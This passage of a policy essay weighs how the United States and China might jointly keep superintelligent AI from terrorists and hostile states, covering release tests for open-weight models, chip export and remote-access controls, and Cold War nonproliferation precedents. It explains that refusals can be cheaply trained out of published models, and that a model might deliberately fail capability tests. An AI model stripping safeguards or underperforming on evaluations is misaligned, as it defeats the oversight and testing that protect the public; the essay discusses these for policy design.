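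Beijing has diplomatic as well as commercial reasons to favour openness. Its 2025 plan for global AI governance promotes open-source cooperation, which appeals to countries that can't build frontier models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that free Chinese models are popular worldwide, including in the United States, and that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A published model runs on its users' chips, so a Chinese company can gain influence abroad without using its own scarce chips.

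This policy is expensive. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. A Chinese company that took the lead might prefer to charge for its model, and the government might not want the model published if its armed forces were using it. Washington's position is also mixed, since the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models.

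### What publication gives away

Nobody can recall a published model, and stripping out its safeguards is cheap. A model usually learns to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and a user can train it to stop refusing. For a model with a trillion weights and 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the rule of six FLOP per weight and token gives

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Fifty of the chips in the earlier examples could do this in 50 minutes. The model's original training took two million times as much computing.

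MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making biological weapons less reliably than American models did. This is a fair criticism of Moonshot, because many people who would misuse a model won't bother to retrain it. But a competent group could have removed better refusals too. The evaluation would be a better measure of the danger of publishing the weights if it showed how much the model could help someone once its refusals were gone.

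A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model can output less of it. This is harder to undo, though a user could restore the material with further training. It would probably not work on a superintelligence, which might deduce what was left out.

### A joint release test

The United States and China could agree to test powerful models before their developers publish the weights. The thresholds in this draft are only a starting point for negotiation.

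| Part | Draft rule | Who would object, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model no more than a year behind the best on agreed general tests | Small developers, because testing costs money and time |
| Capability measured | With safeguards removed: help for novices in making biological weapons, attacks on a defended network, and AI research without humans | Chinese developers, because American companies could keep selling access to equally capable closed models |
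| Threshold | Doubles novices' success; breaks in at least once in 60 attempts; or completes a month-long research project alone | Security officials, who may think it too high; open-model developers, who may think it too low |
| Tester | The developer's national institute, followed by the other country's | Both intelligence services, because each would fear what the other might learn |
| Consequence | No publication, but monitored access allowed; a new test after six months | Independent researchers, poorer countries and American defenders of free speech |

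The rule applies to models based on their scores because training compute would be a poor guide. For example, a requirement to test every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher than Grok 4, a model trained with far more compute.

Biology is the hardest part to measure. If 6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, testers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 12 per cent, at the usual standard of significance, need about

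(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 353

people in each group. A trial with more than 700 novices in a laboratory would take months and cost far more than most developers could pay. Testers could start with written problems and reserve the full trial for models that did well on them. They would need to err on the side of caution, since people often do much better on paper than at the bench.

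The network test is quicker. A model that breaks in on 5 per cent of attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of failing 60 times in a row. A clever model might fail on purpose, so the testers should also train it on similar attacks and see whether its score rises sharply.

Testing by the rival is easier to accept here than in any other part of weight security, because the developer already intends to publish the weights. But if the model failed the tests, the rival's testers would have a dangerous model that nobody else outside the developer had. They should therefore work in the developer's country, on guarded machines, and take away only the scores.

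If a Chinese model broke into the test network four times in 60 attempts, its developer could not publish its weights but could sell monitored access. Over the next six months, software companies would fix the flaws it had exploited, and the testers would add those fixes to their network. If none of the model's 60 attempts then succeeded, the developer could publish it. Waiting wouldn't help nearly as much with a model that failed the biology test, because a country can't update people's immune systems the way companies update software.

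The American government might struggle to enforce the rule against its own citizens. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on publishing weights could fail in the same way if a developer in a third country released an equally capable model. Someone who downloaded a superintelligence would need only chips to run it, whereas a reader of the bomb article would still have needed plutonium to build a bomb.

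No superintelligence could honestly pass this test, so the rule would effectively ban publishing one. Beijing would give up one of its main ways of gaining influence abroad and would probably want something in return, such as guaranteed access to American models for developing countries. The test would be becoming less effective if national institutes never failed a model from their own country, or if the threshold rose each time a favoured company approached it. A company whose model failed at home might also release it through a subsidiary abroad.

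## Controlling chips and rented computing

Even a stolen or published model needs chips to run on, and chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. Very few companies can make the best ones, and they all depend on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Chips are also physical goods, and training takes them in bulk. The 145,000 chips in the earlier example of a secret run would fill about 18,000 servers, which at 130 kilograms each would weigh more than 2,300 tonnes.

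American export controls can cover nearly all advanced chips, even those made in Taiwan, because American software or equipment is used to make them. Since October 2022, Washington has used these controls mainly against China. A joint effort to keep superintelligence from others would need much the same controls.

### Export licences

A company needs an export licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to sell advanced AI chips to China, or to a Chinese-headquartered firm anywhere else. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the June guidance in which the bureau confirmed this.

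In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips going to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and an outside laboratory must test each shipment. A maker that sold 600,000 units of a chip at home could therefore send China 300,000, enough for two secret runs of the size above. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China creates enforcement problems and helps Chinese developers build better frontier models.

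Nobody knows how many chips reach China without a licence. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a median of 140,000. That many chips would nearly have been enough for the secret run, although they went to many different buyers.

Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Others in the network had labelled the goods with the name of a made-up company. At $30,000 a chip, the scheme involved about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for one year of smuggling. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, in a case involving servers worth about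 $390 million. These cases show how smugglers work but give little indication of how many chips they move in total.

### Rented computing and the November rule

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting access. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company under American sanctions, rented access to Nvidia chips through third parties. In October 2023 the bureau barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether renting out the chips counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), partly because data centres there were selling computing to Chinese customers.

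The Commerce Department moved to close this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it announced on 16 November and brought into force on the 19th. The rule's main provisions are:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if only the ultimate parent company is based there.
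- A data centre that starts supplying such companies later, using chips it already has, also needs a licence.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the required reports are made.
- Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt from the rental rule.

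The embargo list has 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a foreign firm can't get round the rule by renting the chips and training a model for a Chinese company. A supplier counts as "knowing" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. If a data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

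The rental rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, times the number of bits in the figures it works on. For Nvidia's H100 this is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure, 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives 330, which fits newer chips that are more than twice as powerful. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 H100s could do as much computing in a little over seven months as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026; roughly, "The Scope and Limits of the American Restrictions on Overseas Cloud Computing") notes that it is unclear whether the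 threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's covered customers together. If it applies to each customer, a data centre could lawfully serve dozens of Chinese laboratories.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. The bureau used to advise that selling computing was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review mocks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate still had to pass it. If a bilateral agreement relied on this rule, a lawsuit could leave the United States unable to enforce its side.

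The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which no administration had enforced. The repeal removed a specific export control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington has thus tightened its rules on the chips that would run a superintelligence while dropping a rule on the export of its weights.

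### Reports, location checks and resale

A government can judge a large rental of computing only if it learns of it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report any who trained a powerful model. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order on which the reporting duty was based. The narrower January 2026 rule requires exporters that sell chips to China to list intended remote users from eight places, including Iran, Russia and North Korea, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A terrorist group's front company in another country would not appear on the list. It could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several providers, none of which would see the whole order.

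Location checks could reveal when someone has moved a chip. A trusted server sends the chip a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can only delay the answer, so he can't make the chip seem closer than it is unless he extracts the key. The check also doesn't show who is renting the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks. Later that year Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Beijing has objected to American tracking of chips.

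The November rule relies on paperwork to control resale. Exporters must warn buyers that certain later uses need a licence, and the duty stays with the chip whoever owns it, even if someone has built it into a foreign machine. A dishonest buyer can ignore the rule, so officials also need physical evidence. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If a country's data centres declared 100,000 chips, which need about 140 MW, but drew only 70 MW, up to half of the chips might be somewhere else or idle, and inspectors would have to check which.

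### Delays in China and Beijing's protest

VOA reported that the bureau's 1 December guidance requires some operators already providing covered services to get permission by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. AnJie Broad warns its clients that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, which it had been expected to release that month. One source said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. These accounts are anonymous. The rule may lengthen Zhipu's delay but probably didn't cause all of it, because it had been in force for only a week and the grace period still covered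 existing rentals.

China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law beyond American borders, in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China has strong means of retaliation, including controls on rare earths, and that the trade truce expires on 10 January.

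The protest points to a difficulty for any joint regime. According to the rule's text, American computing could help its targets develop weapons of mass destruction or attack networks. The two powers would want to keep those capabilities from others, but the rule puts China on the same list as Iran and North Korea. One reason for treating the whole country as a target, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, is that Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion ties commercial technology so closely to the armed forces that Washington can't embargo one without the other.

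### Two Cold War models

From 1949 the United States and its allies ran a similar embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which aimed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM had no treaty, and its members, eventually 17, enforced the controls through their own laws. It probably slowed Soviet computing, but its members had different commercial interests. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines suited to making quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian firm supplied the controllers. The sale became public only in 1987. As the embargo's target, the Soviet Union had good reason to help such sellers.

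The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year the United States and the Soviet Union met with five other suppliers in London, and in 1978 a group of 15 published common conditions of sale. A buyer had to accept international inspection of what it bought, guard it, promise not to use it in explosives and pass the same conditions on to any later buyer. Members later began telling each other about sales they had refused, so that a refused buyer couldn't simply go to the next supplier. China joined in 2004.

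From 1975 until it broke up in 1991, the Soviet Union was both the main target of COCOM and a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States could therefore embargo the Soviet Union while working with it to control sales to others. But the Soviet Union could build its own reactors and had little need for American ones, whereas China still wants the chips that the United States refuses to sell it. Under a suppliers' agreement, China would be asked to help guard chips it can't buy.

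### A suppliers' agreement on third parties

An agreement on the nuclear model might look like this, with numbers for the negotiators to replace:

1. It covers any AI chip above an agreed performance, whoever designed it, and the machines needed to make such chips.
2. Neither power will let its companies sell or rent these chips to terrorist groups on the UN Security Council's list, or to any state that both powers name in a confidential annex.
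3. Anyone else who buys more than 500 must declare where the chips are, get the supplier's consent before reselling them, and identify every customer who rents more than 50.
4. Each power will tell the other within ten days when it refuses a sale. The other won't supply that buyer for three years without consulting first.
5. Buyers must report missing chips within 72 hours, and both powers will receive the report.
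6. Trade between the two powers is outside the agreement.

The third clause sets a low limit of 50 chips because that many might be enough for a criminal campaign. The sixth clause lets Washington keep its controls on China and Beijing keep objecting to them.

Suppose an American supplier refuses to sell 2,000 chips to a trading company that seems to be buying for Iran. Today the company could go straight to a Chinese supplier. Under the fourth clause, Chinese officials would hear of the refusal within ten days and would have to consult Washington before approving a sale, though they might still approve it. Washington would have to decide how much of its evidence to show them, since that evidence might have come from a spy in the trading company.

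China's interest in such rules should increase as it sells more chips abroad. For now, its factories struggle to supply enough chips to train AI at home, according to Paul Triolo. VOA quoted him as calling 2027 "a critical year" for Chinese hardware. Once Chinese firms have chips to spare, an agreement would give Beijing a say in the conditions of sale and might open markets. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American rules. Washington could offer to drop that warning for buyers who met the joint conditions.

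The United States would also gain from such an agreement, because its embargo will weaken once buyers have a good Chinese alternative. Kyle Chan told VOA that the new restrictions would probably widen the American lead at first but could make China's industry less dependent on foreign supply over time. Washington can offer the most while Chinese chips are scarce, but Beijing has the least reason to sign during that period.

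American politics might rule the agreement out. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, calls China "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The Straits Times quotes an analyst who expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter enforcement. The administration also wants the world to use American technology, and the agreement would make it easier for Huawei to compete. Beijing might refuse because agreeing to the annex would mean naming states that it trades with or is bound to defend. Poorer countries might call the agreement a cartel, as many did with the nuclear suppliers, and China courts those countries with open-weight models.

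Exceptions for friends could also weaken a chip agreement. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from a central condition of sale. China later agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that a deal it made before joining the group covered them. Under a chip agreement, Washington could similarly ask for an exception for a Gulf partner, and Beijing for one in Central Asia.

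### What chip controls can't reach

An agreement on sales would not recover the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips already in use. At $30,000 each, 750 chips cost $22.5 million, and used ones would cost less. Developers can also substitute weaker chips for the best ones, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the early American rules underestimated how far they could get by using weaker chips in large numbers. It adds that in 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made processor well beyond what the controls were meant to let China's factories make.

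Thresholds also become less effective as training requires less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, the seven-month run on 750 chips would take about 75 days a year later and 25 days the year after. A superintelligent system might also design good chips that older factories could make.

Chip controls are weakest against someone who already has a model's weights. At the earlier estimate of two agents per chip, 750 chips could run 1,500 agents, about twice the number that attacked Hugging Face. Chip controls would do more to delay a sanctioned state training its own superintelligence than to stop a gang running a stolen one.

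Prices may give the earliest sign that the controls are failing. If a restricted chip costs three times as much in Tehran as in Singapore, smuggling it is probably difficult and risky. If the prices converge while demand in Tehran stays high, chips are getting through. Officials should also watch for buyers who are refused by one power and soon have the other's chips, and for new trading companies that order thousands of chips but have no data centre.

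## Bringing in other states and acting against those that refuse

Many AI chips are outside the United States and China. A buyer that both powers turn away can still look for a data centre in a country that has made no commitments to them, and a laboratory there may train or publish its own model. To keep superintelligence from terrorists and hostile states, the two powers would need other governments to pass laws, admit inspectors and give up any plans to build it themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union once asked other countries to do much the same for nuclear weapons.

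### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help anyone else get them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

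The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty, but in 1965 they presented rival drafts. They disagreed mainly about the multilateral force, an American plan for missile ships under NATO control that would give West Germany and other allies a part in nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union opposed any West German role in those decisions. As the plan lost support in Washington, the negotiators settled on a ban on handing over nuclear weapons or control of them, which still let the United States keep its own weapons in West Germany. In August 1967 the two powers submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspection blank and mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. States without nuclear weapons, including Mexico and Sweden, pressed for more, and the final treaty made disarmament talks an obligation and strengthened the promise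 to share civilian nuclear technology.

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and nine have them today. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq and Libya cheated as members, and North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil and joined. The treaty wasn't the only reason other states didn't build nuclear weapons, because Japan, West Germany and South Korea also had American protection. Even after South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, the United States had to press it to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium.

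Under an AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states would promise not to train a superintelligence or hold the weights of one. In return, they could use the two powers' systems through monitored accounts. This exchange is harder to arrange than the nuclear one because a state that uses a superintelligence for medicine already has access to something that could plan a war. The nuclear treaty's three months' notice of withdrawal would also be too short, since a state could do most of a 100-day training run in that time. The AI treaty could require a year's notice and the return of any chips bought under it.

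### China's bomb, 1963

Before the treaty existed, President Kennedy hoped to stop China's nuclear programme with Soviet help. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that the list ran from propaganda to a blockade, air attacks on nuclear sites and even the use of a small nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought open force was unrealistic, especially if the United States acted alone, but they thought Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". American officials also considered arranging with Moscow to bomb Chinese nuclear sites by "accident", according to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

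In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, and that those without them shouted loudest. Burr and Richelson give several reasons for his refusal:

- China was still a fellow communist state, and he could not easily explain to his own party why he was plotting against it with Americans.
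- France, an American ally, was also refusing the test ban, so he could not agree to isolate China alone.
- Washington still planned the multilateral force. Kennedy was willing to consider giving it up, but his secretary of state objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

A declassified American analysis published by the National Security Archive adds that Moscow probably regarded a significant Chinese arsenal as a distant prospect.

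Moscow had already set back China's nuclear programme for its own reasons. According to the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963), it had stopped sending technology by mid-1960, which greatly slowed the Chinese. It could not take back what it had already given, however. Harriman came to think Khrushchev wanted the test ban partly to isolate Beijing, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. China accused Washington and Moscow of collusion over the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

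An attack on China's nuclear programme might well have failed. American analysts expected China to build a plutonium bomb. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou had room for fewer than half the enrichment stages it needed, when it was in fact months from making enough uranium for a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2001) report in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme and that China could rebuild it. He also doubted that a nuclear-armed China would be as reckless as others feared.

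If Washington asked Beijing to help attack a North Korean data centre, Beijing would be in a position like Khrushchev's. It would have to turn on a neighbour it has promised to defend, perhaps while an American ally was also building a superintelligence. Beijing might be more willing to stop its own companies from supplying the site, much as Moscow withdrew its engineers from China.

### The Kalahari, 1977

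In early August 1977, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that South Africa had built a nuclear test site and asked for "energetic efforts" to stop it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister. A Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert, where workers had drilled two 750-foot shafts, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

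The Americans checked the claim for themselves. A draft reply to Brezhnev, Christopher (1977), *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, asked for the coordinates and size of the site, presumably so that American satellites could examine it. On 13 August Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, set out a plan for the State Department:

1. Warn South Africa that a test would have the most serious consequences for relations with the United States.
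2. Ask Moscow to take no action for a week that could get in the way.
3. Ask France, the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power programme, to join in demanding an inspection.
4. If South Africa refused, end American nuclear cooperation and consider further measures.

On 15 August Carter told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the finding, according to Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper report from that month. France publicly warned South Africa. The Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US on President Carter's Press* (1977) records that on 23 August Carter called on South Africa to accept international safeguards and stop trying to develop a nuclear explosive. By the end of the month South Africa was assuring other governments that it would not carry out any kind of nuclear explosive test. The Independent reported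 that Armscor, South Africa's state arms company, later confirmed that the country's leader had ended preparations when "international opinion turned against him".

Several conditions made this work. Washington didn't have to trust Moscow, because it could check the claim with its own satellites. The two countries with the most leverage, the United States and France, had their own reasons to prevent a test. South Africa wasn't a Soviet client, so Moscow gave up nothing, and no great power was prepared to defend a South African bomb. The most urgent demand, that South Africa not test, was narrow. South Africa could comply while insisting that it had never planned a test, and satellites could show whether the site stayed inactive.

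The pressure achieved less than it seemed to. South African officials later said they did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium for a nuclear explosion and were preparing a trial without it. South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*. American analysts had correctly judged in 1977 that the United States could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. Eight months after the discovery, they were still far from certain what South Africa was doing, according to the National Security Archive's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*.

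The warning also suited Moscow because it came shortly before an anti-apartheid conference in Lagos. British officials noted the timing, according to *Pages 28-31 from FCO 452131* (2023), a Foreign Office file. A government that receives such a warning should expect the sender to have mixed motives, but it should still check the facts.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. It was harder to stop because it was spread across front companies in Dubai, a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts, and engineers and workshops in several other countries. Many of these suppliers worked where export controls were weak.

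The great powers had also protected Pakistan, the country it came from. In the 1980s the United States kept sending aid despite evidence of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, because it needed Pakistani help to arm the guerrillas fighting Soviet forces in Afghanistan. China helped Pakistan build its bomb. When Libya later handed over what it had bought from Khan, inspectors found a warhead design with notes in Chinese.

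American and British intelligence watched the network for several years before acting openly against it. Acting sooner might have exposed their informants and let other branches escape, but the sales continued while they waited. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later Libya, which was already in secret talks with London and Washington, announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes. By the time Khan confessed on television in February 2004, Iran and North Korea already had his technology. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

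A future Khan could sell a superintelligence's weights along with smuggled chips and the services of engineers to run it. Officials might still intercept the chips in transit, but the weights could be sent electronically. Waiting years to map the seller's whole network would make little sense when a buyer could make a thousand copies of the weights in a day. The two powers should therefore agree beforehand on when they would act even if it meant losing an intelligence source, for example when a seller has the weights and is looking for a buyer.

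### From warning to force

The two powers' responses to a state or group could range from passing on a warning to dropping bombs. The mildest steps have clear legal support, but the most violent ones have much less.

| Step | Legal basis | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | Any government may tell another what it knows, within its own secrecy laws | Low, unless the warning is false and someone acts on it |
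| Common guidelines | None needed; each power applies its own law to its companies | Very low |
| Sanctions | A Security Council decision under Article 41 of the UN Charter binds every member; without one, a state may restrict its own trade within its treaties | Moderate; the target may retaliate, or its patron may make up the losses |
| Interdiction | A state may search cargo in its own ports; at sea it usually needs the consent of the country whose flag the ship flies | Moderate to high; a boarding can become a fight |
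| Sabotage | Doubtful; a state injured by a breach of law may take limited countermeasures short of force | High; the target may blame the wrong country |
| Force | Security Council authorisation under Article 42, or self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51 | Very high, above all if the target or its patron has nuclear weapons |

Sanctions fail most often because a patron shields the target. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed tighter UN sanctions on North Korea, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel that monitored the existing ones. When Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions on Iran in 2025, Russia and China called the move invalid. Even if the United States and China agreed on AI sanctions, Russia could veto them. But the two powers could bypass the Security Council by withholding chips, repairs or model access themselves, which would hurt the target because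 they control most of the supply.

It might help if each power took responsibility for the countries that depend on it. Beijing would press North Korea, and Washington would press an ally or Gulf partner that broke the rules, much as the Western suppliers pressed South Africa. Each would use its influence in private, without appearing to give in to its rival. Russia is the hardest case, because neither power can dictate to it and it could protect its own client states.

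A state that stops a ship at sea may have no legal right to seize its cargo. In December 2002 Spanish marines boarded the freighter *So San* and found North Korean missiles bound for Yemen, but the United States let the cargo continue because it found no legal ground to keep it. The next year the United States started the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which governments promise to stop such shipments where the law allows and some agree in advance to let their ships be searched. China has never joined. A joint list of banned AI hardware would therefore work best in ports, where customs officers can act without anyone else's consent.

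The two powers would find it hard to carry out sabotage together, since each would have to show the other its cyber weapons. More realistically, one would act and the other would say nothing publicly. But the second power could secretly warn the target, and the first might never find out.

Military force has a poor record against weapons programmes that can be moved. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Iraq then put more effort into a secret uranium programme. After American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer verify where its highly enriched uranium was. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips but not copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. An attack could stop a state that was still training its first superintelligence, though the state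 might then try again in secret.

The timing of each step matters more with AI than it did in the Kalahari. For example, Chinese intelligence might learn that a sanctioned state was collecting 50,000 smuggled chips in a building that could draw 70 MW. At the rate used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or 58 days. Beijing could give Washington the location without saying how it knew, as Brezhnev did, and American satellites could look for the cooling equipment. The state's patron could then demand a visit within a week. If the state refused, both powers could cut off spare parts and electrical equipment and ask its neighbours to search shipments. In 1977 less than three weeks passed between Brezhnev's letter and Carter's public demand, so the same pace would leave more than five weeks of the run.

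If the state had already stolen the weights of a superintelligence, it could skip training and run about 100,000 agents on the first day. The two powers would then have to act while the chips were still arriving, and at 2,000 a week the building would take 25 weeks to fill. The two powers should leave sabotage and force out of any standing agreement, because Beijing would probably not sign one that could commit it to attacking a partner.

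### Programmes against nuclear terrorism

Sanctions and threats target governments, but a terrorist group may operate where the government is weak or unaware of it. After the Khan network came to light, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It forbids states from giving any support to nonstate actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make such attempts a crime, guard dangerous materials and control exports. At China's request, the sponsors removed a reference to interdiction.

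Resolution 1540 probably already forbids a government from knowingly giving an AI model to a group that wants it for biological weapons, but it doesn't require anyone to guard model weights. A similar resolution on AI could require states to protect the weights of dangerous models, report thefts, identify people who rent large amounts of computing, and punish anyone who passes a restricted model to a terrorist group. Many states have been slow to pass the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, and the committee that reviews them can't punish anyone. Some governments also objected that 15 Council members were making law for everyone else.

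In 2006 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. The two countries co-chaired it, China joined in its first year, and membership grew to 89 states. Participation was voluntary. Members trained customs officers, practised tracing stolen material and rehearsed responses to an attack. The initiative suspended its meetings after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An AI version could hold exercises on stolen model weights or runaway agents, but a third country should run the secretariat so that work can continue when the two powers quarrel.

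The Nunn–Lugar programme, which two American senators proposed in 1991, paid to secure and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and related American programmes paid for better locks and fences around nuclear material and gave weapons scientists civilian work. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of poorly guarded highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Russia accepted help because it was short of money. It let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint security work the next year.

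The two AI powers could similarly pay for better security at laboratories in third countries. A laboratory in Brazil or Kazakhstan might accept guards, sealed servers and staff checks if someone else paid for them, though it would be wary of equipment from either power alone. The two could fund the work together and let the host choose from suppliers both had approved. They would have to keep paying for years, because the next generation of AI agents may be able to steal weights that are safe from criminals today.

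### Guidelines and threat intelligence

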